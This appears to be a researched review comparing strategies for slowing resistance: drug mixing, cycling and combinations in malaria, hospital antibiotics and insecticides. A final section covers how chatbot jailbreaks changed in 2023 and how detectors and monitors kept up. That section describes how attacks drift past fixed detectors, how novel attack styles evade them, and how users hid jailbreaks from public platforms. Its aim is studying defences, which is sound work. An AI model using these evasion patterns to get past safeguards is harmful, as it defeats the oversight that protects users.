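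Switching sooner also slowed resistance. Across both models and both triple ACTs, the mutation reached between 1% and 17% of parasites after ten years if the country switched at once, and between 24% and 45% if it waited five years. As the simpler calculations suggested, the benefit also depends on how rare parasites resistant to all three drugs are at the start. In simulations of the other triple ACT, artesunate-mefloquine-piperaquine, such parasites made little difference if they began below 1%, but if they began at 4%, they reached 35% of parasites in one model and 25% in the other within ten years.

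### When cycling does better

In 14 of Tran and colleagues' 16 comparisons, artemisinin resistance took 1.3% to 47.9% longer to reach 1% under mixing than under cycling. In the other two, it took 1.3% and 7.6% longer under cycling. Mixing also usually led to fewer treatment failures than cycling, or about as many. But in the setting with less malaria and where resistance reduced parasite fitness only slightly, two cycling schedules led to fewer failures than mixing and two led to more.

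Cycling delayed resistance longest when some drugs worked better than others and the schedule started with one that still worked well. The simulations begin with many parasites already resistant to amodiaquine, as in Africa when ACTs arrived. A fixed mix gives the amodiaquine ACT to a third of patients from the first day. A programme that uses one drug at a time can start with the lumefantrine ACT, which cures more than 92% of infections with these parasites, and may not need another for years.

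The piperaquine ACT shows why the order matters. It works very well at first but fails more often than the others once parasites resist both of its drugs. In a rotation that changed treatments every five years, starting with this ACT meant that its use ended before artemisinin resistance had spread. The reverse order did worse because it introduced the ACT in years 10 to 15, when resistant parasites were already circulating. Tran and colleagues found no general rule for choosing the order, because the best choice depends on how resistance to each drug will develop, which planners don't know in advance.

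A mix can also be adjusted when the drugs are unequal. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing emergence risk of double-resistant and triple-resistant genotypes of Plasmodium falciparum* that, in some settings, an equal three-way mix produced more parasites resistant to both artemisinin and amodiaquine than cycling did. Dropping the amodiaquine ACT and splitting patients evenly between the other two ACTs solved the problem.

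Sequential use, which these modellers call adaptive cycling, can do worse than a fixed schedule, even though it keeps each drug for as long as it works. The programme decides to switch when failures pass 10%, but resistance is already common by then, and the simulated switch takes another year. When Tran and colleagues lengthened that delay, failures rose substantially. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, parasites highly resistant to both drugs in the piperaquine ACT reached 1% after 7.2 years under sequential use, 15.5 years under five-year cycling and 14.9 years under mixing.

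These simulations barely test the main argument for rotation, that resistance might fade while a drug is out of use. With three ACTs used for five years each, a 15-year simulation ends before any of them is used again. In a 20-year simulation only the first one returns, and artemisinin is in use throughout because every ACT contains it. Tran and colleagues report that they deliberately kept the fitness cost of resistance low because high costs generally give mixing a large advantage. High costs might seem to favour rotation instead, since they should make resistance fade faster.

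### What happens when most infections get treated

*Policy options for deploying anti-malarial drugs in endemic countries* (Antao and Hastings, 2012) is less favourable to mixing. It simulated parasite genetics over 200 generations, or about 40 years, and counted a strategy as finished when 10% of infections resisted treatment. Mixing lasted longer than sequential use when treatment reached a low or moderate share of infections, but sequential use lasted slightly longer when the share was above about 45%. Combining all the drugs in one treatment lasted about as long as mixing.

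A small calculation helps to explain why the share matters. As in the insecticide formulas, let x be exposure, here the share of infections that get treated, and suppose that a drug cures every sensitive infection it reaches. Let s be the fitness cost, which a resistant parasite bears only in untreated patients. With one drug in use, resistant parasites outgrow sensitive ones each generation by a factor of

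(x + (1 − x)(1 − s)) / (1 − x)

With two drugs mixed equally, a parasite that resists one of them survives in only half of the treated patients, so the factor is

(x/2 + (1 − x)(1 − s)) / (1 − x)

As with the insecticides, sequential use of two drugs lasts twice as long as using one, whereas under mixing, resistance to both drugs grows at the same time. The table shows the results for a fitness cost of 10%.

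| Share of infections treated | Advantage of resistance, one drug | Advantage of resistance, two drugs mixed | Life of mixing relative to sequential use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.025 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 1.57 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| 70% | 3.23 | 2.07 | 0.81 |

Mixing halves the advantage that resistance gives parasites in treated patients but leaves its disadvantage in untreated patients unchanged. When few infections are treated, that disadvantage cancels most of the remaining advantage. When most are treated, few parasites are in untreated patients, so the disadvantage hardly matters, and the main effect of mixing is that two drugs lose effectiveness at the same time. Mixing and sequential use last equally long when about 45% of infections are treated. As that share approaches 100%, the useful life of mixing falls towards half that of sequential use. A filter normally screens every request,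 which corresponds to treating every infection, the condition in which mixing does worst.

The calculation also shows why a higher fitness cost favours mixing over sequential use, but it can't fully explain Antao and Hastings' result. With no fitness cost, the formula predicts that mixing never delays resistance quite as long as sequential use does, whereas their simulations gave much the same pattern with or without that cost.

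They were responding to a 2008 model by Boni, Smith and Laxminarayan that found stronger benefits from mixing, and they think two of its assumptions probably account for the difference. First, the 2008 model left out competitive release. People in malarial areas often carry several strains at once, and a drug that kills the sensitive strains lets the resistant one spread without competition. Second, the model let any parasite mate with any other, although parasites mate inside mosquitoes, almost always with others from the same person's blood. If that person has just taken a drug, only resistant parasites may be left to mate, so mating does less to break up combinations of resistance genes.

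Later models allow people to carry several strains, and mixing still usually delays resistance longest, even when three quarters of patients get treatment. But Tran and colleagues measure treatment as the share of people with symptoms who get a drug, while Antao and Hastings measure it as the share of all infections that are treated. Immune carriers seldom seek treatment, so treating 75% of patients could mean treating fewer than half of infections. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues also warn against extending their findings to places where nearly everyone gets treated.

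The studies also measure different things. Antao and Hastings measure how long a strategy lasts, holding the share of infections treated fixed. The later models count treatment failures over a set period, and in them effective treatment can reduce malaria, sometimes to the point of elimination. A strategy that keeps drugs working early on therefore also scores better in these models by reducing malaria.

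The later evidence for mixing is also less varied than the number of papers suggests, because the 2015, 2024 and 2025 studies all use versions of one model. Maciej Boni is an author of all three, and of the 2008 study. An assumption built into the model would affect all three studies, though this overlap is no reason to think they are wrong. Triple ACTs have stronger support because results from a separately built model also favour them.

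### Does mixing create parasites that resist everything?

Mixing selects for several kinds of resistance at the same time, and when parasites mate, their offspring can inherit resistance from both parents. This process, called recombination, was long the main worry about mixing because it could in principle produce parasites that resist every available ACT sooner under mixing than under cycling.

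Antao and Hastings tested for this and found that mixing did no worse than sequential use, as long as programmes acted when 10% of infections resisted treatment. If programmes waited until 50% did, multi-resistant parasites became more common under mixing. Leftover drugs are another risk, because a patient who takes an ACT while the partner drug from a different ACT is still in the blood has in effect received a combination. Heavy drug use therefore gradually turns mixing into combination treatment.

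Combinations did worst on this measure. By the time a combination failed, most of the resistant parasites in the simulations could survive all of its drugs, because treatment had killed those that resisted only one.

This doesn't contradict the good results for triple ACTs, because a combination can last longest and still leave the worst parasites behind when it fails. Antao and Hastings looked at which parasites remained when a strategy failed, while Tran and colleagues looked at how long resistant parasites took to appear. In Tran and colleagues' simulations, parasites resistant to artemisinin, piperaquine and mefloquine took 1.3 to 2.3 times as long to reach 1% under a triple ACT of those drugs as under mixing or cycling.

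Li and colleagues looked at recombination more closely, expecting mixing to produce multi-resistant parasites earlier. They summed the daily share of parasites that were multi-resistant over a 20-year simulation. Where at least 1% of young children carried malaria parasites, the total under mixing ranged from about the same as under cycling to 80% lower. Where only 0.1% did, the totals differed little. Mixing had the highest total in one of these low-prevalence settings, but it was equivalent to less than one day on which every parasite was multi-resistant.

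Mixing probably does well because it keeps each kind of resistance rare for longer. Parasites with two different rare kinds of resistance seldom end up in the same mosquito. The chance is on the order of one in 10,000 if each kind makes up 1% of the population, and one in 100 if each makes up 10%. Cycling makes one kind of resistance common, then selects for the next among parasites that already have the first. In Tran and colleagues' simulations, triple resistance took 56% to 95% longer to reach 1% under mixing than under cycling.

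They also found that 80% to 97% of the matings that produced double resistance happened after a mosquito bit one person who carried several strains. This supports Antao and Hastings' decision to limit mating to parasites from the same person. But resistance appeared at about the same time when the researchers switched this kind of recombination off.

### Rwanda, where resistance had already spread

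Most of these simulations start with little or no artemisinin resistance. Rwanda is a harder case because R561H, a mutation that more than doubles the time artemisinin takes to clear half of the parasites, was already spreading there. Zupko, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling policy interventions for slowing the spread of artemisinin-resistant pfkelch R561H mutations*, fitted the individual-based model to the country's 30 districts and estimated that 36% of parasites would have the mutation by the end of 2023. They then simulated 26 policy changes starting in January 2024. The table shows median results after five years for a selection of them.

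| Policy | Treatment failures per month | Parasites with R561H |
|---|---|---|
| Lumefantrine ACT for 3 days (existing policy) | 23,500 | 82% |
| Lumefantrine ACT for 5 days | 13,100 | 69% |
| Amodiaquine ACT | 14,100 | 70% |
| Piperaquine ACT | 60,800 | 90% |
| Best mix (75% amodiaquine ACT, 25% piperaquine ACT) | 11,900 | 67% |
| Lumefantrine-amodiaquine triple ACT | 2,100 | 43% |
| Mefloquine-piperaquine triple ACT | 1,900 | 47% |

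The best mix halved the number of failures, but taking the existing drug for five days did nearly as well. Mixes in which the piperaquine ACT made up three quarters of treatments did not improve on existing policy, so mixing does not remove the need to choose good drugs. None of the mixes kept the failure rate under 10% for ten years.

In the simulation, switching everyone to the piperaquine ACT reduced malaria at first, but piperaquine resistance spread to more than half of parasites within three years. The artemisinin then had no effective partner drug, and R561H spread faster than if Rwanda had changed nothing. This result depends on piperaquine resistance developing in Africa much as it did in Southeast Asia, which Zupko and colleagues consider the study's largest uncertainty.

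They also tried using the piperaquine ACT for three years and then replacing it with an even mix of the amodiaquine ACT and a five-day course of the lumefantrine ACT. This gave 11,800 failures a month, about the same as the best mix. Rotation can apparently match mixing, but only if a programme withdraws a drug before it fails.

The triple ACTs did far better, and so did giving each patient two different ACTs in sequence. These options reduced failures by 81% to 92%. Giving two ACTs in sequence needs no new drug, although patients may be less likely to finish the longer course. Over ten years the two triple ACTs diverged, with a failure rate of 2.1% for the lumefantrine-amodiaquine version and 18.8% for the mefloquine-piperaquine version, as piperaquine resistance spread. R561H still became more common under the triple ACTs, but more slowly.

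### What health authorities are doing

WHO has called on African countries to diversify their ACTs, and its 2024 guide explains how to introduce several first-line treatments. WHO updated its general malaria guidelines on 10 September 2026. MESA's *WHO guidelines for malaria (September 2026)* (2026) lists four changes, including a new formulation of the lumefantrine ACT for very small babies. None of the four concerns triple ACTs or multiple first-line therapies.

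Thirteen countries had officially adopted several ACTs as equal first-line treatments, according to Li and colleagues, but patients there may not get them in the planned proportions that the models assume. In many other countries, private sellers already stock a variety of ACTs, whatever the official policy. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues noted in 2023 that no field evidence yet showed that mixing slows resistance.

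*Evaluation of Segmentation, Rotation, and Geographic Delivery Approaches* (Audibert, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) describes two pilot projects set up to find out whether health systems can manage these strategies. In a district of Burkina Faso, the choice of ACT depended on the patient's age, pregnancy and place of treatment. In Kenya, one county changed its ACT every eight months and another after a year, while a third kept the same one for comparison. The Kenyan trial lasted two years, long enough to expose supply problems but too short to show much about resistance.

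Audibert and colleagues also interviewed 200 officials and health workers in seven other African countries. The interviewees slightly preferred giving different ACTs to different types of patient, partly because they felt they already did something similar. They worried about paying for the change, retraining staff and running out of the ACT meant for one group. Giving that group whichever drug is in stock would undo the planned mix.

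In 2025, Tran and colleagues reported that three African malaria programmes were planning faster rotations, with each treatment taking a turn of one, two or three years. They expected one-year turns to have benefits similar to those of mixing, because parasites would encounter a new partner drug after only a few generations. They considered the lumefantrine-amodiaquine triple ACT the most desirable longer-term option. A phase 3 trial had finished recruiting patients, and they thought the drug might be available in some African countries in 2027.

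Artemisinin resistance is meanwhile spreading across East Africa, according to an Imperial College London study reported in GMJ News' *Artemisinin Resistance Surges in East Africa, Threatening Malaria Treatment Efficacy* (2026). By mid-2024, five mutations linked to slower clearance had each been present in more than 20% of parasites somewhere in East Africa or Ethiopia. In the Ethiopian survey, allAfrica reports, one such mutation appeared in 10% of samples nationally and 48.6% in the Gondar area. Those samples date from 2019 to 2023, so the present figures may well be higher.

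The same survey complicates the idea of resting a drug. Ethiopia stopped using sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine to treat malaria more than 20 years ago, yet 42.8% of the samples tested still had a set of five mutations linked to strong resistance. The researchers suspect that private sales of the drug and the use of a related antibiotic in HIV care have kept up the selection pressure.

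## Has rotation been tested outside malaria models?

Hospitals have compared rotation with mixing in real patients, and neither strategy has clearly worked better. For insect control, there are fewer usable trials and the evidence comes mostly from models, most of which favour combination over rotation.

Intensive care units are a good place to compare cycling antibiotics with mixing them. Many of their patients take antibiotics, bacteria pass quickly from one patient to the next, and resistance can respond to a change of drugs within weeks. A unit can therefore try one strategy and then the other, which a malaria programme couldn't do on any useful timescale. The choice mainly concerns the first antibiotic a patient gets, before the laboratory has found which drugs will kill the infection.

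### Why early hospital models favoured mixing

Doctors took the idea of cycling antibiotics from crop rotation, hoping that resistance to each drug would fade while that drug was out of use. Influential models from 1997 and 2004 suggested that mixing would work better, for the same reason as in malaria. Bacteria that resist one drug often end up next in a patient taking another. Many clinicians came to believe theory had shown that the most varied use of drugs was best.

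Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing*, argue that theory had shown no such thing. The early studies compared mixing with a few example schedules and gave both drugs the same properties. To see why that matters, suppose that 90% of infections resist drug A and 10% resist drug B, and that doctors can't tell which patients have which. If half the patients get each drug, 50% get one that works. If everyone gets B, 90% do. In general, if a share a of patients gets drug A, and shares p and q of infections resist A and B, the share of patients on a working drug is

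a(1 − p) + (1 − a)(1 − q)

This is linear in a, so the best choice is always to give everyone the drug with less resistance, unless p and q are equal. Which drug that is changes as resistance changes, so the ward ends up cycling. The worst policy, always using the drug with more resistance, is also a form of cycling, and mixing falls between the two.

The example measures how many patients get a working drug today, not how long the drugs will last, and Beardmore and colleagues accept that a different goal could lead to a different answer. But they also simulated two of the earlier kinds of model, in which resistance evolves. In the case they show in most detail, switching to the drug with less resistance beat the best possible mix in almost every run.

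Beardmore and colleagues also point out that a ward that switched drugs fast enough would in effect be mixing them. In models of this type, some cycling schedule therefore always does about as well as the best mix, though others do worse. But when they gave the two drugs identical properties, good cycling schedules were rare and switched drugs too fast for any hospital. The early models may therefore have been right about two equally good drugs on a practical schedule, and wrong only as a general rule.

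### Trials in intensive care

Cobos-Trigueros, Solé and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, followed 969 patients over 35 months in an eight-bed unit in Barcelona. The unit alternated between mixing and cycling. During mixing, each new patient who needed this kind of antibiotic got one of three classes, different from the one given to the previous patient. During cycling, the preferred class changed every six weeks. Staff swabbed patients on admission and then three times a week.

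Excluding an outbreak from an outside source, 19.3% of patients picked up resistant or potentially resistant bacteria during mixing and 15.4% during cycling. The difference was not statistically significant, and infections, length of stay and deaths were also similar. However, the comparison was weak because the researchers planned the analysis afterwards and patients in the cycling periods were somewhat sicker on arrival. Doctors could also depart from the schedule. Depending on the class, only 65% to 78% of patients on these antibiotics got the scheduled one during its turn, so cycling included a fair amount of mixing.

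A larger trial compared antibiotic cycling with mixing in eight European intensive care units. Each unit spent nine months on six-week cycling and nine on mixing, in random order, with a month's gap between them. Monthly surveys found similar levels of resistant bacteria under both. Because ward averages can hide differences in individual risk, van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, examined individual patients' records from seven of the units.

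Patients acquired resistant bacteria in 62 of 855 eligible admissions (7.3%) during cycling, compared with 39 of 758 (5.1%) during mixing. This difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13). After adjusting for age, length of stay and other factors, the odds of acquiring resistant bacteria were 38% lower under mixing, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% lower to no difference. Doctors also took fewer samples during mixing, so they may have missed some cases.

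Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the strategies do not differ. A more cautious reading is that the trial rules out a large advantage for cycling but not a useful one for mixing. The Barcelona results leaned towards cycling, and such disagreement between studies is expected if the true difference is small.

Raymond (2019), in *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse*, suggests why the European trial might have missed a real benefit. When it began, 28% of patients already carried resistant bacteria, and these strategies should work best while resistance is rare. All three regimens contained beta-lactams, a family of related antibiotics, and some bacterial enzymes can break down several of them. Each unit was also a small, fairly closed community where staff and patients kept passing the same resistant bacteria to each other. Raymond notes that mixing worked better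 when a whole hospital used it, and that successful trials used six regimens. Beardmore and colleagues point out that such results may have other causes, including lower use of the drug in question.

### Cycling compared with ordinary practice

Most hospital studies of cycling compared it with whatever doctors had been doing before, not with mixing. Abel zur Wiesch, Kouyos and colleagues (2014), in *Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals*, found 46 such studies, of which 11 were good enough to pool. Cycling cut infections from about 30 to 25 per 1,000 patient-days, and resistant infections from about 27 to 20, counting a bacterium once for each scheduled drug it resisted. Both reductions were only just statistically significant.

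They became non-significant after adjustment for patients who already carried the bacteria when admitted. The estimated fall in resistant infections shrank to 3 per 1,000 patient-days, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15 to a rise of 9. Caution is also needed because taking part in a study can change how doctors prescribe, and hospitals where cycling failed may not have published. Abel zur Wiesch and colleagues think ordinary practice was roughly a form of mixing, but in some hospitals one drug may have dominated. If so, the studies show that cycling is better than relying on one drug, which is a much easier test than beating mixing.

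To explain why cycling might work, they built a model in which doctors switch a patient's drug if the patient gets worse. Earlier models had kept patients on the same drug until they left hospital. When doctors could switch drugs, cycling beat mixing over a range of moderate cycle lengths, and 30 days worked well in nearly all settings. Switching slows the rise of bacteria that resist the current drug. Meanwhile, patients carrying bacteria that resist the other drug go home, which is largely why resistance to that drug is less common in the ward by the time the ward uses it again. Cycles shorter than five days did no better than mixing, and very long ones did worse.

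Two reasonable models give different results for cycling because of one assumption about what doctors do with patients who aren't improving. Trials have not settled which result is right. Beardmore and colleagues reviewed clinical data covering nearly four million patient-days and concluded that the data vary too much to call either strategy a success. One unit that cycled two drugs reported fewer infections with MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*, while researchers elsewhere blamed cycling for an outbreak of multidrug-resistant bacteria. An analysis of 42 hospitals found no significant link between the variety of antibiotics in use and the proportion of resistant bacteria.

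They think theory should lead us to expect roughly this kind of conflict between trials. Results depend on the choice of drugs, their order and the length of each turn, and a trial can test only one or two of the possible schedules. A different schedule might have reversed the result, so further trials of the same kind may not help much.

### Combinations and switching on measured resistance

Combination has a clearer advantage in hospital models. Tepekule, Uecker and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling antibiotic treatment in hospitals*, simulated a ward for 360 days with 500,000 random sets of assumptions. They compared combination, mixing, 30-day cycling and each of two drugs alone. Combination left the fewest patients infected in 57% of cases, and in 70% of the cases where using more than one drug helped. When combination came first, it usually beat the next-best strategy by a wide margin,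 whereas the other strategies only came first narrowly.

Combination treatment could also fail badly, mostly when bacteria resistant to both drugs emerged under it at least a tenth as often as singly resistant bacteria emerged under one drug. It also failed badly when resistance to both drugs reduced the bacteria's fitness much less than the sum of the reductions from each resistance alone. Tepekule and colleagues consider both conditions biologically unlikely. The robot experiment with *E. coli* described earlier also mostly favoured combination. But clinical trials of combinations usually compare them with a single drug, not with cycling or mixing, and their results conflict.

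Another option is to switch drugs based on test results. Kouyos, Abel zur Wiesch and Bonhoeffer (2011), in *Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards*, simulated this in a ward with 20 beds and two drugs. Laboratory results took two days on average and covered only patients with symptoms. If tests in the past week or two had found resistance to drug B but not to drug A, everyone starting treatment got A. Otherwise the ward mixed the drugs equally. In most conditions this led to less resistance than either always mixing the drugs or switching between them every 90 days.

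The strategy works because a ward is small enough that the last patient carrying bacteria resistant to drug A sometimes recovers or goes home. The ward can then use A alone, which clears the bacteria resistant to B without favouring any others. When Kouyos and colleagues removed chance from the model, as if the ward were very large, a version of the strategy did little better than mixing. The benefit also shrank when more new patients arrived with resistant bacteria.

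Beardmore and colleagues disagree that switching needs chance to work. The disagreement probably arises because Kouyos and colleagues gave both drugs the same properties, so in a large ward there would be no lasting difference to respond to. When one drug is better than the other, measurements are useful in a population of any size. Tepekule and colleagues tested switching in a model without chance and found that it beat mixing and fixed cycling, though combination still won about as often as before. Some hospitals have tried similar policies, but Beardmore and colleagues knew of none that had followed their rule exactly.

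### Insecticides and weedkillers

The most quoted figure in favour of combination comes from the REX Consortium, which reviewed research on resistance to pesticides and drugs. *Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories* (Sudo, Takahashi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the consortium found 16 theoretical papers comparing combination with rotation. Combination did better in 14, rotation did better in one, and one was inconclusive.

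The number of papers favouring combination is weak evidence of how often it would do better in the field, because each modeller chooses which conditions to simulate. Li, Kanitz and Madgwick (2026), in *The effect of linkage disequilibrium on the evolution of resistance*, sampled conditions at random and got nearly the opposite tally. Rotation did better in 74% of 30,000 cases, or 58% once they allowed for chance. Their sample included many insecticides that kill fewer than half the insects they reach, and Li and colleagues warn against reading the totals as advice. Combination still did better where both insecticides were highly effective and some insects escaped exposure, the same conditions that favour it in the simpler formulas. The 57% figure for antibiotics also depends on which conditions were chosen.

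Hobbs, Weetman and Hastings (2023), in *Insecticide resistance management strategies for public health control of mosquitoes*, modeled resistance as a trait to which many genes each add a little, whereas most earlier models assumed that a single mutation makes an insect resistant. They simulated 220,000 sets of conditions for up to 500 generations, or about 50 years. Rotation and sequential use lasted equally long in 72% of cases, mostly because both reached the end of the simulation, and each outlasted the other in 14%. Where they tied, rotation kept average and peak resistance lower. Combining two insecticides with identical properties, each at full dose, never did worse than using them separately, and it outlasted both alternatives in 34% of cases. When the insecticides differed, the combination occasionally did worse.

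However, Hardy (2022), in *Delaying quantitative resistance to pesticides and antibiotics*, also modelled resistance that depends on many genes, and found that combination did worse than rotation or mixing if the pests were already partly resistant. Hobbs and colleagues ran half their simulations with some resistance at the start, and combination still never did worse than the alternatives. The results may differ partly because the studies define failure differently. Hardy measured the time until the first pest with substantial resistance to either pesticide appeared, while Hobbs and colleagues measured the time until more than 10% of mosquitoes would survive a standard test.

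The better strategy also depends on the insect's life cycle. Sudo and colleagues simulated 28 types of life cycle and found that combination always did best if a tenth of the sensitive insects survived treatment. If none survived, rotation sometimes did better, for example with pests that, like the Colorado potato beetle, can move into a treated field and encounter the insecticide before they mate. A combination then leaves almost only doubly resistant insects to mate with one another. Rotation also leaves insects that resist only the current insecticide, and these pass on their sensitivity to the other one.

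### Why field researchers stayed sceptical

According to Sudo and colleagues, most researchers who work with real pests still doubted the case for combination in 2017. One reason was that combining pesticides intuitively seems to increase selection pressure, while rotation leaves each pesticide unused for a time. Field researchers also had reason to distrust the models, which often covered a single species and measured how long resistance took to appear but not how many pests were left in the field.

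Field evidence has not been strong enough to change their minds. South and Hastings cite a review in which eight of ten empirical studies favoured combination over sequential use. But Hardy describes almost all the empirical work as badly designed, often without replication or random assignment, and carried out on pests that already had high levels of resistance. Hobbs and colleagues note that trials of mosquito control generally last two or three years, which is probably too short to show that one strategy delays resistance longer than another. Rotation is also slower in malaria control than in farming, because a treated bed net is meant to last three years, while a farmer may spray every month.

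Some field evidence supports rotation. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* cites an experiment in which changing the type of herbicide every year left 59% less blackgrass after seven years than using one type throughout. This is a good reason not to rely on a single herbicide. But the figure measures the amount of blackgrass left, not its resistance, and the comparison did not include combining herbicides. In the paper's own simulations of another weed, rotating two herbicides did not reduce the risk of resistance compared with using one.

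### How much confidence the ranking deserves

Blanquart (2019) notes in *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* that models of antibiotic resistance usually predict that either sensitive or resistant bacteria will take over completely. In reality, most kinds of resistance stay at an intermediate level for decades, or seem to be heading for one. A model that gets this wrong may still rank two strategies correctly, but its estimate of how much longer one of them lasts deserves little trust.

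The advantage of combination over rotation is the best supported part of the ranking, because it appears in models of quite different organisms and in laboratory experiments. That advantage depends on both agents being effective, some of the population escaping them, and resistance to both being rare. The evidence for mixing over cycling is much weaker. It comes largely from malaria models that share an origin, and the hospital trials suggest that any difference is small, at least where resistance is already common.

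Rotation may do little better than sequential use unless resistance fades during the rest period, which it often doesn't. Raymond gives the example of tuberculosis, where early attempts to cycle drugs within patients failed because resistance did not decline quickly enough. In bacteria, one piece of DNA can carry resistance to several drugs, so using any of them preserves resistance to the rest. Further mutations can also remove the disadvantage that resistant bacteria have when the drug is absent. Switching drugs based on measured resistance avoids some of this problem, since a drug comes back only when tests suggest it will work, but most of the evidence for this approach so far comes from simulations.

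## How do jailbreaks change while filters and refusal training are in use?

The jailbreaks in circulation changed during 2023, but slowly enough for a regularly retrained detector to keep up. It is much less clear that filters or refusal training caused the change. Outside researchers have had to work from forums, prompt-sharing websites and a few public collections of chatbot conversations, mostly from 2023, because AI companies do not share their records of what users type. Those records would be the closest equivalent to the swabs hospitals take from patients to see which resistant bacteria are spreading.

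### A detector that went out of date

Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from between February and December 2023. They built a detector from a small open language model that reads only the user's prompt, trained it on the first month of data, and then left it unchanged. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless queries, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

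The number of jailbreaks getting through rose from 2 to 55 in every 1,000. Blocking 1% of harmless requests instead of 0.1% would have cut the final month's figure to 25. But that would block ten times as many harmless requests, which is a serious drawback because a chatbot gets far more of them than jailbreaks.

Having people label each week's prompts to retrain the detector is too expensive at scale, so Piet and colleagues used the detector's own labels. Each week after the first month, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained a new detector on all the data collected so far, treating those labels as correct. Over the whole period, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed from about 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests blocked, and retraining on human labels did no better.

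This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones. The detector still recognised them, though with less confidence, and training on them prepared it for the next small change. It could not learn from attacks that it had labelled harmless.

The method needs enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for one retrained on human labels. (These figures are for a looser setting that blocks 0.3% of harmless requests.) When they also retrained monthly instead of weekly, it missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% with no retraining. Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about, to save money, was slightly worse than not retraining.

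### Catching attacks of a new kind

Self-training fails if an attack looks nothing like earlier ones, so Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording. The monitor first checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. If so, a language model separates the exploit from its payload, the harmful request. The monitor then attaches the exploit to ten other payloads, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the exploit as a universal jailbreak.

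While wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer. The retrained detector did better on the same data, and it can block a prompt before the model answers. But on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, the monitor caught 79% and 51% of those that drew harmful answers, while the detector caught 14% and 10%. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to show human analysts possible new threats, which the analysts could then add to the detector's training data.

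A detector that stopped nearly all jailbreaks in circulation in 2023 stopped only about one in eight attacks that used methods developed by researchers. Evidence about one of these populations may therefore not apply to the other.

### Did defences cause the change?

Piet and colleagues built their detector after people had written these attacks, so it cannot have selected for them. If any defence did, it was one that the AI companies had in place in 2023. Piet and colleagues think that successful jailbreaks evolved as companies trained their models to refuse known ones. That is plausible, but the way they assembled the data would produce some drift anyway.

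About 3,000 of the jailbreaks simulate what people might have used. They come from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits at random and later paired each draw with a harmful request. About half the draws favoured exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured exploits that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The second rule itself produces turnover in the data. The researchers also treated each exploit as unknown until the day it received the most votes, which makes some older exploits look new.

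*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 79 jailbreaks from the same website and reports that the site stopped updating after May 2023. If so, most of the change in this part of the data after May comes from votes shifting among exploits that were already listed. Votes could have shifted because OpenAI had made some exploits useless, but also because people got bored or because a good exploit took months to become popular.

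The rise is also based on small numbers. The website contributes about 280 jailbreaks to any four-week period, and 5.5% of that is about 15. Since the same exploit can be drawn many times, one or two popular exploits that the detector had never learned could account for most of the misses.

The other 900 or so jailbreaks are real posts from forums and prompt-sharing sites, which Piet and colleagues took from Shen and colleagues' collection and checked. The posts have genuine dates, but they show only that someone shared a jailbreak, not how many people used it.

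### How jailbreaks spread

Shen and colleagues' collection is still the most detailed public record of jailbreaks in circulation. It covers December 2022 to December 2023 and contains 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, of which 1,405 are jailbreaks. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families, which they call "communities". About 91% of the families had fewer than nine jailbreaks. The table compares these small families with the larger ones.

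| | Small families | Large families |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources where they appeared | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts sharing them | 2 | 24 |
| Average time in circulation | 42 days | 208 days |
| Average success rate against GPT-3.5 | 64% | 69% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks spread because users share them and write variants, while others soon disappear. The last row only weakly supports this. The success rates come from testing a sample of prompts from each group on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The widely shared jailbreaks were barely more effective than the obscure ones, and 16 of the 129 obscure prompts tested worked more than 95% of the time. The families that appeared last were not necessarily more effective either.

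One likely reason is that most jailbreaks still worked. A better jailbreak has an advantage only if the defence stops worse ones, and in early 2023 ChatGPT's safeguards stopped too few for that advantage to be large. A jailbreak's popularity may then have depended more on where someone posted it and who saw it.

Very few people refined the jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept producing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days on three Discord servers and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. These figures count only people who posted, so far more people could have copied and used the jailbreaks.

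Most families appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, websites became the main place for sharing new jailbreaks, contributing more than 75% of them. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection. Public records will therefore tend to miss the jailbreaks whose users hide them best, or date them too late.

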